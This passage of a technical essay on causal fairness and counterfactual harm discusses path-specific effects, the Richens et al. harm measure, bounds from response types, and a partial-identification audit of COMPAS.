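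| Members of group 0 apply to | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department that suits them | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A random department | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The department that doesn't suit them | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a share $p$ of group 0 would pick the suitable department, the direct effect is $p$, so even perfect experiments cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1. The mediation formula always gives 0.5 because it uses only data that the three models share, and that value is correct only for the random choosers.

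In the first and third models, $V$ influences both the department and the decision, so it is an unmeasured confounder. Researchers can usually detect a confounder by comparing records with experiments, but they can't detect this one that way because it affects the choice of department only in group 0 and the hiring decision only in group 1.

A court that considered the choice of department to be the applicants' own business would want to know the direct effect. In the third model, the company rejects every member of group 0 without reading the form, but the direct effect is zero because they would also have failed as members of group 1. The court could instead ask how much group membership matters when someone else assigns the department. This controlled direct effect is 0.5 for either department in all three models, but it does not depend on where people would actually apply.

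### Splitting the attribute

The one way to observe $Y(1,M(0))$ is to break the attribute into parts. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate this with smoking. Suppose that smoke causes lung cancer, while nicotine doesn't but affects health in other ways. A non-smoker who wears a nicotine patch then has a smoker's nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke, so her health is the outcome under "smoking" along the nicotine path and "not smoking" along the smoke path.

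Experiments that swap the names on job applications do the same for race, because they leave the applicant's history unchanged. If researchers sent the invented company real applications from group 0 under names typical of group 1, it would hire all, half or none of them, and the researchers would know from the result which model is true. So the claim that the cross-world assumption is untestable applies to experiments that set the attribute as a whole.

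If a program computes the decision $Y$ from recorded inputs alone, an auditor can enter a real applicant's mediator with the other group's label and see the resulting $Y$. Leaving the attribute out of the inputs removes the direct effect completely (*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, 2020). This test is impossible for human decisions that nobody can rerun, such as Berkeley's admissions in 1973. It is also impossible when the fair and unfair paths both pass through the applicant's own life, because the auditor cannot change that life by editing an input.

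### The kite graph

Suppose a person's group, $A$, affects which school she attends, and let $R$ be 1 if the school is well known. Her school affects her skills, $S$, and the hiring decision, $Y$, depends on both her skills and the school's name. Someone might accept the path $A \to R \to S \to Y$ but object to $A \to R \to Y$. The graph is called a kite graph because the arrows among $R$, $S$ and $Y$ form a triangle, and the arrow from $A$ hangs off it like a string.

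To isolate the path through skills, we need $Y(R(0), S(R(1)))$, the decision she would get with the school name she would have in group 0 and the skills from the school she would have attended in group 1. *PC-Fairness* (2019) calls a variable like $R$, which takes one value along the chosen paths and another everywhere else, a witness node.

Assuming independence doesn't solve the problem here, because $R(0)$ and $R(1)$ are the same variable in two worlds, and the same background factors produce both. A child whose parents push her into a good school in one group would probably have pushy parents in the other. In the company example, one could at least argue that the factors behind the choice of department are unrelated to those behind the hiring decision.

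The numbers from the qualification example show the size of the problem. Let 60% of people attend a well-known school if $A$ is set to 0 and 70% if it is set to 1, and let $h$ again be the share who would attend one only in group 0. Suppose that everyone at a well-known school acquires the skills, nobody else does, and employers hire people who have both the skills and the school's name. Then $Y(R(0),S(R(1)))$ is 1 only for people who would attend a well-known school in either group. They make up $0.6-h$ of the population, which is between 0.3 and 0.6. Relative to the 60% whom employers would hire in group 0, the effect through skills is between −0.3 and 0, even though this graph has no unmeasured confounding.

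Whether a kite arises depends on the question as well as the graph. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018), the preprint of Chiappa's paper, gives Shpitser's rule for writing out the nested counterfactual, which works backwards from the outcome. Along arrows outside the chosen paths, causes take the values they would have at the baseline setting of the attribute. Along arrows on the chosen paths, the procedure repeats one step further back. If a variable appears under both settings, its two values have to come from the same person, and the data don't determine how they pair up.

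### Oxygen readings and hidden causes

Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to overestimate it in patients with dark skin. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked how much this error affects whether intensive-care patients receive invasive ventilation and for how long. Race can also affect ventilation through other measurements associated with the oxygen readings, such as blood gases, laboratory values and vital signs.

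Let $A$ be 1 for black and 0 for white patients, $O$ the oxygen variables, $L$ the other measurements and $C$ what doctors knew before admission. Zhang and colleagues compare the average outcome under $A=1$ with the outcome that would result if the oxygen variables alone behaved as they do for white patients. The second quantity is

$$E[Y(1, L(1), O(0, L(1)))] = \sum_{c,l,o} E[Y \mid A{=}1, l, o, c]\,P(o \mid A{=}0, l, c)\,P(l \mid A{=}1, c)\,P(c).$$

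$L$ affects the decision both directly and through $O$, so it could have been a witness, but this question involves only $L(1)$. A study of the effect of race through $L$ alone, excluding $L$'s influence on the oxygen readings, would also involve $L(0)$ and so would have the kite structure.

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to 37,222 admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston. The path through the oxygen variables lowered the rate at which black patients received ventilation by only 0.21 percentage points in the national data and 0.46 in Boston, but it lengthened their ventilation by 2.3 hours in the national data and 7.4 hours in Boston. Part of this effect may not come from the oximeter, because the oxygen variables include the patient's true saturation, measured from arterial blood, as well as the oximeter's reading.

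The confidence interval for the Boston figure is narrow, from 6.9 to 7.9 hours, but it accounts only for sampling error. The formula also requires that $L$ and $O$ have no hidden common cause, and Zhang and colleagues say that the effect is not identifiable if they have one. An undiagnosed lung disease could be such a cause. Black and white patients with the same laboratory values might then have the disease at different rates, and the formula would attribute the resulting difference in oxygen levels to race.

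Randomising the mediators in a trial would not remove the problem. We would learn how patients respond to imposed values of $L$, but the disease would still link the value $L$ would take for a patient in one group to the oxygen level she would have in the other. The solution is to measure the hidden cause or a good proxy for it, which is Nabi and Shpitser's first recommendation.

If that is impossible, they suggest constraining a larger effect that the data do identify and that includes the unfair path. This works only if the effects along all the included paths have the same sign, since otherwise a helpful effect could cancel out a harmful one. As a last resort, they suggest calculating bounds. They reject a proposal by Zhang, Wu and Wu to cut paths out of the causal model until the effect becomes identifiable, which they call "redefining success". Their objection seems right, because a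 predictor that is fair in the altered graph may still be unfair in the world that the original graph described.

### Harm along a path

A treatment can also hurt people by one route and help them by another. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, mention a housing programme that gave American families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Among adolescent boys, the vouchers raised the long-term risk of mood and behavioural disorders, mostly through changes in their neighbourhood and school. Yan and colleagues extend the fraction negatively affected to such cases. Let $A$ now be a drug, $M$ its toxicity and $Y$ the patient's health, with higher values better. They define

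$$\begin{aligned} \text{direct fraction} &= P(Y(1,M(0)) < Y(0,M(0))), \\ \text{indirect fraction} &= P(Y(1,M(1)) < Y(1,M(0))), \\ \text{total fraction} &= P(Y(1,M(1)) < Y(0,M(0))). \end{aligned}$$

The direct fraction is the share of patients whom the drug would make worse off even if toxicity stayed at its untreated level. The indirect fraction is the share whom the change in toxicity makes worse off.

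Average effects add up along the paths, but these fractions don't. Each person's health moves in two steps, from $Y(0,M(0))$ to $Y(1,M(0))$ and then to $Y(1,M(1))$, and a fall at one step can cancel a rise at the other. In the example that Yan and colleagues give, half the population goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, and the other half goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0:

| | $Y(0,M(0))$ | $Y(1,M(0))$ | $Y(1,M(1))$ | Harmed |
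|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 0 | 1 | Directly |
| Second half | 0 | 1 | 0 | Indirectly |

Everyone ends where they started, so the total fraction is zero, but the direct and indirect fractions are each one half. The average direct and indirect effects are both zero, so the averages alone would reveal nothing on either path. In general, the two fractions sum to at least the total, because anyone who ends up lower must have fallen at one or more of the steps. In a simulation by Yan and colleagues, the drug helps on average along both paths, yet the direct fraction is 0.410, the indirect fraction 0.223 and the total 0.220.

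It is debatable whether the people in the table have been harmed. Nobody experiences the outcomes in the middle column, and if harm means being worse off than without treatment, nobody is harmed. Yan and colleagues present the path-specific fractions as a complement to the total, useful for deciding whether to redesign a treatment. This use is easiest to defend when someone can block the path. If doctors could keep toxicity at its untreated level, the second half of the population would gain and the first half would lose, but the total fraction of zero does not show this. The same decomposition might help to divide responsibility when the mediator is another agent's action.

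The fractions also depend on the order of the steps. Yan and colleagues change the treatment first and then the mediator. In the published paper, Chiappa changes the mediator first, measuring the average indirect effect as the change from $Y(0,M(0))$ to $Y(0,M(1))$. In the company example, this effect is zero in all three models because the company rejects everyone from group 0 whatever department they choose. The version used above ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 across the three models.

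Path-specific harm is subject to the difficulties described in both this section and the last. Suppose being hired is the good outcome in the company example. The indirect fraction is the share of people who would get the job as members of group 1 if they applied where members of group 0 do, but not if they applied where members of group 1 do. It is 0.5 if members of group 0 choose the suitable department, 0.25 if they choose at random and 0 if they choose the wrong one.

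Yan and colleagues assume sequential ignorability, which rules out the first and third models and fixes the distribution of $Y(1,M(0))$. Even then, the data don't determine which value of $Y(1,M(0))$ goes with which value of $Y(1,M(1))$ in the same person, so they use Makarov bounds to calculate the range of fractions that the separate distributions allow. If the cross-world assumption is false, the true fraction can lie outside that range.

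## How far harm resembles fairness

The qualification example can also describe a medical trial. Let $A$ be a treatment instead of a group, with 0 for the default and 1 for a new drug, and let $W$ be recovery. Then 60% of patients recover under the default and 70% on the drug. The share who would recover only under the default is $h$, which can again be anything from 0 to 0.3.

A predictor that favours someone for her group is as unfair as one that penalises her, so the share that matters for fairness is still $0.1 + 2h$, the gainers plus the losers. For harm, only the share of losers, $h$, matters. In both cases the trial determines the share of gainers minus the share of losers, which is 0.1, but not either share alone. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, in every causal model, an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between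 the action and the default.

The unknown value of $h$ can change a decision. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent subtract $\lambda$ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where $\lambda$ is its aversion to harm. The drug then scores $0.7 - \lambda h$, and the default scores 0.6 because it cannot do harm compared with itself. An agent with $\lambda = 1$ should prescribe the drug if $h$ is below 0.1 and withhold it if $h$ is above 0.1. The drug scores higher for every possible $h$ only if $\lambda$ is below 1/3.

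The value of $h$ matters even more for a patient who took the drug and did not recover. 30% of patients do not recover on the drug, and these include the share $h$ of all patients who would have recovered under the default. The probability that the drug prevented her recovery is therefore $h/0.3$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so a court could not learn from this trial whether the drug harmed her.

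### What an average can prove

If recovery had fallen from 70% to 60%, the losers would outnumber the gainers, so the drug must have harmed at least 10% of patients, and perhaps as many as 40%. (Interventionist harm, which compares only expected utilities, would count the fall itself as the harm.) An average that stays the same proves nothing about either question. The two questions come apart when the average rises:

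| Average success, from $A=0$ to $A=1$ | Is the predictor counterfactually fair? | Is the action harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.6 | No | No |
| 0.6 to 0.6 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | No | Unknown |

Averages can prove an action harmless only in degenerate cases, such as a disease from which nobody recovers under the default.

Yan and colleagues contrast harm with causal fairness, which they describe as a matter of disparities between groups. They add that data can identify most fairness criteria but can only set limits on the fraction of people negatively affected. Both points hold for demographic parity and average effects, but counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals, and data can likewise only set limits on it.

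Richens and colleagues draw a narrower contrast. The formula for harm explicitly includes how one person's actual and counterfactual decisions pair up, while the formula for counterfactual fairness only compares two probability distributions. That is correct, but the pairing can still enter the fairness formula through the condition on recorded features, as it did when the employer had recorded who holds the qualification.

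Doctors usually record a patient's features before treating her, so the treatment cannot have affected them. A randomised trial then identifies the distribution of outcomes under each option for patients with the same features. A fairness-style criterion, which compares only these two distributions, would need nothing more. Harm would still depend on how each patient's outcomes under the two options are paired, so in this respect it is harder to measure.

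Fairness and harm are also alike in that observers cannot infer from an AI system's behaviour alone how fair or harmful it believes its decisions to be, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

### Who can run the experiment

A hospital can randomly assign a drug, but nobody can randomly assign a person's race, so the 60% and 70% in the fairness version were hypothetical. An auditor who has only records must also assume no unmeasured confounding or accept wider ranges.

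The drug example shows how much wider the range of possible harm is without a trial. Suppose doctors gave the drug to half the patients, for reasons they did not record, and that 60% recovered on the default and 70% on the drug, as before. Among patients on the default, the drug would have harmed at most the 60% who recovered. Among patients on the drug, it harmed at most the 30% who didn't recover. The share of patients the drug would harm could therefore be as high as 0.45, and we would not know whether the drug helps on average. A trial would lower the limit to 0.3 and show the average effect.

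An AI agent that decides from logged inputs offers a similar advantage if the log is complete, because analysts then know everything that influenced the action. But ethics committees will not approve a trial of an action that everyone expects to be bad.

Fairness auditors can at least rerun a program with a different group label, but nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Richens and colleagues note that simulations are an exception, because the analyst knows the background factors and can measure the counterfactual directly.

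### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the fairness question has a deeper problem than a missing experiment. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one mechanism could in principle change while the others stayed the same. The usual graph for the Berkeley admissions has one arrow from sex to department choice and another to the admission decision. It treats sex as a trait that a person has before it produces any effects.

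In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If being a woman in 1973 partly consisted in being steered towards certain subjects, then we cannot even imagine changing an applicant's sex while leaving the steering alone. A model can avoid this problem by treating sex as a set of bodily features, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it then leaves out what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, rather than just irrational or mean treatment of people with a certain body. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) makes a related point about all social categories: we have to say what the categories are before we can suppose that someone belonged to a different one, and there is no agreement on what they are.

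Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report the standard reply, from Pearl and the philosophers Clark Glymour and James Woodward, that something can be a cause even if no one can manipulate it. This answers the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, whose slogan was "No causation without manipulation". It answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann less well, because they doubt that the manipulation has a clear meaning.

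A better reply is to choose a narrower intervention that everyone understands, such as swapping the names on job applications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments make the same mistake, presumably because a name conveys the whole social meaning of a group rather than a bare trait. Even so, the experiment shows whether this employer responds to this name. But it measures only the direct effect. Counterfactual fairness also depends on what the applicant's schooling and test scores would have been, and the objection still applies there, since two analysts could agree on the data and the graph and still mean different things by "had she been a man".

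Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal graphs with diagrams of what makes up a social category, and ask how the group's meaning would change if some of those features changed. That might help decide which practices are wrong, but the answer would be about a group, so a rejected applicant couldn't learn from it what would have happened to her.

The objection hardly applies to harm. A doctor can give a drug or withhold it, and a firm can hire an applicant or reject her. If a firm rejects someone because of her race, we judge whether the rejection harmed her by comparing it with hiring her, so we don't have to imagine her with a different race. The difficulty returns if the supposed cause of the harm is itself a social status. Richens and colleagues say that their definition extends to events that no agent chose, such as a disease, so one could try to apply it to being born into a disadvantaged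 group. We would then have to say what it means to be born into another group.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the equations

A designer can make a predictor counterfactually fair by using only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. The nearest counterpart for harm is to take the default action. Richens and colleagues prove that the default action has zero expected harm in every causal model, so this guarantee holds even if the designer's causal graph is wrong.

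It is also much less useful. A predictor built from unaffected variables may still distinguish between people, whereas an agent that always takes the default has learned nothing from its data. The default may also be dangerous itself. Suppose the guidelines call for the treatment mentioned earlier that kills 20% of patients. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who does so causes no harm by this measure, even when a patient dies of an allergic reaction.

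Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who proposed a rival definition of harm, criticised this feature. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline. They claim only the trivial truth that an action does no harm compared with itself, not that the default is morally right. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on the choice of default.

Knowing the mechanism sometimes gives a better guarantee. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an \$80 investment for Alice. Her expected return is \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. The assistant could multiply her stake by up to 20, which raises the average return most but turns a loss of \$100 into a loss of \$2,000. It could also make a trade that adds \$10 to whatever she would have earned, so the trade cannot harm her. As long as her investment is too small to move the market, anyone can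 look up afterwards what she would have earned without the assistant. The counterfactual is easy to settle because the assistant doesn't affect the background factor, the market's movement, and that factor later becomes visible, whereas the factors that decide whether a patient recovers rarely do.

### What the analyst has to choose

Analyzing fairness requires choosing a protected attribute and, for path-specific criteria, the paths that are allowed to carry its influence, while analyzing harm requires choosing a default and a utility.

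The choice of default can change whether an action counts as harm. For example, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is a friend, the natural default is that he gets no clubs, so she has failed to benefit him but hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They consider this a strength, since people who talk about harm usually have some comparison in mind.

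The utility matters because harm requires a ranking of outcomes. A drug that prolongs life but causes constant pain might harm one patient and benefit another who has the same symptoms and response but different preferences. Counterfactual fairness needs no ranking, since any difference violates it. An auditor can therefore apply it where people disagree about which decision is better, but can't use it to distinguish a predictor that makes members of a group lose their jobs from one that changes which of two equally good jobs they get.

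Judging harm can also require a choice of causal paths. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, Bob has \$2 and Alice steals \$1 from him, which prevents a better thief, Eve, from stealing both. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The two cases have the same causal model with different labels. In both, Bob is better off than if Alice had done nothing, so the total harm is zero, but he is worse off if we hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so there is direct harm. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case and not in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that we care about the direct harm of the theft and the total harm of the shot. This fits the intuitions, but the choice doesn't follow from the causal model.

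An action can be harmful without being unfair, and unfair without being harmful. As Richens and colleagues point out, someone can apply a harmful action fairly, for example by giving every patient a dangerous drug regardless of race. A lender that gives one group a discount on its standard terms acts unfairly, but it harms nobody if those terms are the default.

### A number for the harm of a drug

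Richens and colleagues nevertheless calculate a single value for harm from real trials. They start from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, in which Crippa and Orsini (2016) combined five randomised trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The trials measured patients' improvement in points on a symptom scale. On the combined curve, the average gain over a placebo peaks at 10.4 points at 19.3 mg a day and falls slightly at higher doses.

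To calculate harm, Richens and colleagues turn this average curve into an equation for each patient:

$$Y = \theta_1 a + \theta_2 f(a) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $a$ is the dose, $f$ is a fixed curve, and $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects the patient's symptoms. The coefficients $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ vary between patients according to normal distributions centred on Crippa and Orsini's estimates. The default is a dose of zero, and the utility is the improvement $Y$.

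The equation settles how outcomes pair up within a patient, because she keeps the same $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\varepsilon$ at every dose. When we compare her on a dose with herself on none, $\varepsilon$ cancels, and her gain is $\theta_1 a + \theta_2 f(a)$. If gains have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected harm is

$$s\,\phi(m/s) - m\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(m/s)\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. At 19.3 mg, $m$ is 10.4 and their parameters give an $s$ of about 4.0. About 0.4% of patients then do worse on the drug than they would have done without it, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points.

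Richens and colleagues find that a slightly lower dose reduces the average effect by 2% and the harm by 90%. An agent with $\lambda = 100$ would choose 17.3 mg. The harm is already tiny under the model, so the 90% reduction is small in absolute terms.

The value of $s$ comes from uncertainty about the average curve rather than from differences between patients. Richens and colleagues use variances of 0.03 and 0.10 for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, but in Crippa and Orsini's analysis these numbers measure the uncertainty left by finite trials. More trials would shrink them, and the calculated harm would fall towards zero even if patients' responses still varied just as much. Richens and colleagues also treat the two coefficients as independent, for simplicity. Crippa and Orsini's estimates have a covariance of −0.05, and including it would reduce $s$ to less than 2.

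Other models fit the trials and give very different amounts of harm. In one of the five trials, patients on a placebo improved by 5.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 21.1, and patients on 20 mg improved by 14.5, with a standard deviation of 20.2. If both sets of outcomes are normally distributed, each of these models reproduces those figures:

| How a patient's two outcomes pair up | Share worse off on the drug | Expected harm (points) |
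|---|---|---|
| Those who do best on the placebo also do best on the drug | Almost none | Almost 0 |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 37% | 7.5 |
| Those who do best on the placebo do worst on the drug | 41% | 12.2 |

The third model is far-fetched, but the second is not unusual. Richens and colleagues prove that a model with unrelated outcomes exists for any outcome data. They also say that clinical researchers make the same assumption when they treat the difference in risk between two trial arms as the drug's harm.

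The recommended dose depends on the model too. Under Richens and colleagues' equation, outcomes vary slightly more on the drug. Given this trial's placebo figure, the standard deviation would rise from 21.1 to about 21.5 at the peak dose, too small a change for trials with about 100 patients per arm to detect. The five trials show no clear trend in the spread as the dose rises.

Suppose instead that the spread is the same at every dose. If every patient gains the same amount, the harm is zero at all the doses in the trials, so an agent should choose the most effective one, 19.3 mg. If a patient's outcomes at different doses are unrelated, the harm depends only on the average gain and is smallest at the dose with the largest gain, again 19.3 mg. No degree of aversion to harm would justify 17.3 mg in either model. The case for the lower dose depends on the assumption that patients' responses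 vary more as the dose rises.

Richens and colleagues present the study as an illustration and acknowledge that their method needs the causal model or a good approximation to it. When neither is available, they suggest an agent use the largest harm compatible with the data.

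## Bounds: reporting the range the data allow

Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent use the largest harm compatible with the data. Finding it requires searching every causal model that fits the data, and there are infinitely many because the background factors could be anything and the equations could have any form. But if each recorded variable takes only a few values, most differences between the models don't affect the answer, and a computer can search the differences that do.

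### Response types

In the qualification example, 60% of people would hold the qualification in group 0 and 70% would in group 1. A person's background factors might include her parents' income, her teachers and her health, but this model considers only whether they lead to the qualification in group 0 and whether they do in group 1. That leaves the four possibilities in the earlier table. Each is a response type, a rule that gives a variable's value for every setting of its direct causes. People who would respond in the same way have the same type, even if their backgrounds differ.

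Let $p_{10}$ be the share of people who would hold the qualification in group 0 but not in group 1, and define $p_{11}$, $p_{01}$ and $p_{00}$ in the same way. However complicated the background factors are, they affect the model only through these four numbers. Since $h$ is $p_{10}$, we can find its range by solving this problem twice:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise, then maximise}\quad & p_{10} \\ \text{subject to}\quad & p_{11}+p_{10}=0.6, \\ & p_{11}+p_{01}=0.7, \\ & p_{11}+p_{10}+p_{01}+p_{00}=1, \\ & \text{no share below } 0. \end{aligned}$$

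The first two constraints make the model match the experimental results. The target and the constraints are all sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. You can also solve it by hand, because the constraints leave only $h$ free. The answer is the range from 0 to 0.3 that we found earlier by subtraction.

The method also works for quantities whose bounds are harder to find by inspection, and it identifies the model that produces each end of the range. At the upper end, $h=0.3$, everyone would have the qualification in at least one of the two groups, and a critic who finds that absurd has a reason to reject that value.

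If the 60% and 70% come from records rather than an experiment, the two groups may contain different mixtures of types, so there are eight unknown shares instead of four. The records still supply only one figure for each group, which is why the drug's possible harm rose from 0.3 to 0.45 when doctors chose who received it. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* allows some confounding but assumes a limit on its strength, and the paper's intervals depend on that limit.

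### Bounds for fairness criteria

*Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) bounds counterfactual fairness with a simpler argument, which *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2021) restates. If the protected attribute affects none of a person's recorded features, she would have the same features in the other group, and the data identify her counterfactual prediction. If it affects some of them, we don't know what values they would have taken, so the auditor tries every value and reports the lowest and highest predictions.

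For a member of group 0 who holds the qualification, this argument allows any chance from 0 to 1 of a favourable prediction if she were in group 1. That range is valid but wider than necessary, because the argument ignores the 70% figure, which limited her chance of losing the qualification to 0.5.

*PC-Fairness* applies response types, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994, to fairness criteria in general. An auditor chooses which recorded facts to condition on and which causal paths count as unfair. The probability of the records and the size of the unfair effect are both linear in the shares of the types, so the auditor can minimise and maximise the effect as above. Since the search covers every model that fits the graph and the records, nobody can justify a narrower interval without further assumptions.

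The auditor also chooses a tolerance $\tau$. If the whole interval lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the predictor is fair. If the whole interval lies above $\tau$ or below $-\tau$, the predictor is unfair. Otherwise the data do not settle whether it is fair.

The method's developers tested it on artificial data from a model with known equations, so they could compute the true effects. The model had four binary variables and no unmeasured confounding. The first row below is an effect along chosen paths, averaged over the population. The other rows are counterfactual effects for people with particular recorded features.

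| Effect | True value | Earlier bounds | *PC-Fairness* bounds | Verdict at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen paths | 0.179 | −0.261 to 0.266 | 0.177 to 0.184 | Unfair |
| Features 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 | Undecided |
| Features 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 | Fair |
| Features 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 | Unfair |
| Features 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 | Undecided |

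The earlier bounds decide none of the five cases, and the new ones decide three.

The results were much worse when the artificial model had a hidden common cause. For four sets of features, the true effects lay between −0.09 and 0.15, but every interval was exactly 1 wide. An effect is the difference between two probabilities, and the records determine only the one for the group a person actually belongs to. Here, the data allowed the other to be anything from 0 to 1.

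On the Adult census data, the researchers used seven attributes and divided people into eight groups by age, education and marital status. Judged by their intervals at the same tolerance, the outcome was unfair for four groups, fair for one and undecided for three. In the group with the largest effect, the protected attribute changed the probability of the outcome by between 0.44 and 0.53. These intervals cover every model of the kind the program searches, but they don't account for errors that all those models share. Fawkes and colleagues' test suggests that no model of the usual kind is right about this dataset when the protected attribute is sex.

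Computation is another limit. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes has 16 response types, one with three causes has 256, and one with five has more than four billion. *PC-Fairness* suggests listing types only for the variables that prevent identification. In the kite graph, that means the variable that takes two values at once. We needed types only for the school when we worked through the school example by hand.

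### The COMPAS study

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) replaces the linear program with random sampling and learns the causal graph from data instead of assuming it. It mainly applies this method to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants (45% against 23%).

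The Fast Causal Inference algorithm first looks for variables that are independent of each other, either outright or among people who are alike in other respects. It then returns every causal graph that fits these independences, including graphs with hidden common causes. The researchers discarded graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as those in which sex affects age or a new charge changes the number of earlier charges. One graph remained for each protected attribute.

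The next step limits the number of states a hidden factor can have. For race, the graph contains four variables with two values each: race, the seriousness of the charge, the number of prior charges and the score. They have 16 possible combinations. The study proves that for any causal model with this graph, another model with at most 17 states per hidden factor gives the same records and the same value of the fairness measure. Like the reduction to response types, the limit therefore simplifies the problem without changing the bounds.

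The last step is Gibbs sampling, which explores models by changing one part at a time. The computer starts by giving each defendant a random hidden state and building equations that reproduce the records. In each round, it draws a new state for each defendant from those that could have produced her record, then draws new equations and probabilities to match the states. Each round gives a causal model and so a value for the fairness measure. The researchers discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept 4,000, and reported the middle 95% of the values. On 50,000 simulated records, these intervals contained the true effects.

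The study counts a COMPAS score above 5 as high. These are its intervals for changes in the probability of a high score:

| Attribute | Gap in the records | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American or other) | 0.254 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| Age (over or under 30) | −0.202 | 0.033 to 0.451 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 |
| Sex (male or female) | 0.063 | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 |

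The gap is the first-named group's rate minus the other's. The direct effect is measured in the opposite direction, so the positive figures for age mean that people over 30 would get higher scores if COMPAS treated them as younger.

The interval for race is narrow mainly because the learned graph has no path from race to the score, and the bounding method contributes little. Under that graph, changing a defendant's race would not change the score, so the spurious effect equals the score gap in the records, which the data identify. The interval's width comes from the finite sample and the finite number of rounds, and it would shrink with more of both.

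For the same reason, the study finds that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. That finding depends on the learned graph, in which only hidden common causes connect race with the other variables. But the study's introductory diagram, which we used earlier for the standard fairness model, has an arrow from race to the prior criminal record. If that arrow belongs in the graph, COMPAS could violate the criterion, and none of the 4,000 sampled models would reveal the violation. The researchers acknowledge that a different learning algorithm could produce a somewhat different graph.

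They don't conclude that COMPAS is fair. They think a spurious path should count as unfair when the outcome is a program's output, because the program might infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against African-Americans. This worry seems reasonable, but it's a judgement about what fairness requires, which the interval can't support or undermine.

For age and sex, the graph allows causal effects, and the intervals are wide. The spurious effect of age could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Even the sign of age's causal effect is unclear. Among defendants under 30 with more than two prior charges, being over 30 would raise the probability of a high score by 0.03 to 0.37 if the current charge is a misdemeanour and by 0.01 to 0.25 if it is a felony. The direct effect in the table has the opposite sign. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different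 people and different paths, but an auditor could report little from them. For defendants with fewer prior charges, the sampler did not converge, and the study gives no result.

### A 95% interval is not a worst case

The study describes its interval as containing the fairness measure for 95% of the models that could have generated the data. There are infinitely many such models, so taking a percentage of them requires weights. These come from a prior, a probability distribution over models that the researchers choose before they look at the data. Data can shift weight between two models only if the models predict different records.

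The qualification example shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Suppose the experiment was so large that the 60% and 70% are exact. The Dirichlet family, a common choice of prior for a set of shares, has a parameter $\alpha$, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it more probable that people are spread evenly over the types. The COMPAS study uses this family for its hidden states, with a small $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, every $h$ between 0 and 0.3 is equally probable, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.01 to 0.29. With $\alpha = 10$, it runs from about 0.10 to 0.22.

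Both priors fit the experiment perfectly. The agent with $\lambda = 1$ from the last section should withhold the drug when $h$, the share of patients the drug harms, is above 0.1. Based on the second interval, the agent would withhold it, although the data are compatible with no harm.

The study suggests that anyone who wants the worst case can use the smallest and largest sampled values instead. This helps, but the sampler rarely draws models with low prior probability. With $\alpha = 10$, the extremes of 4,000 draws would typically be about 0.06 and 0.26.

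A similar problem arises when several graphs fit the data, because the method gives each graph equal weight. If there were 50 candidate graphs and only one implied serious discrimination, that graph would have 2% of the weight, and its answer could fall outside the 95% interval. The researchers say that considering more graphs should widen the interval. That is true of the worst-case interval, but the middle 95% does not always widen.

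### How many people an action could harm

For an outcome that is either good or bad, no search is necessary. Let $\mu_0$ be the success rate under the default and $\mu_1$ the rate under the action. The share of people whom the action harms satisfies

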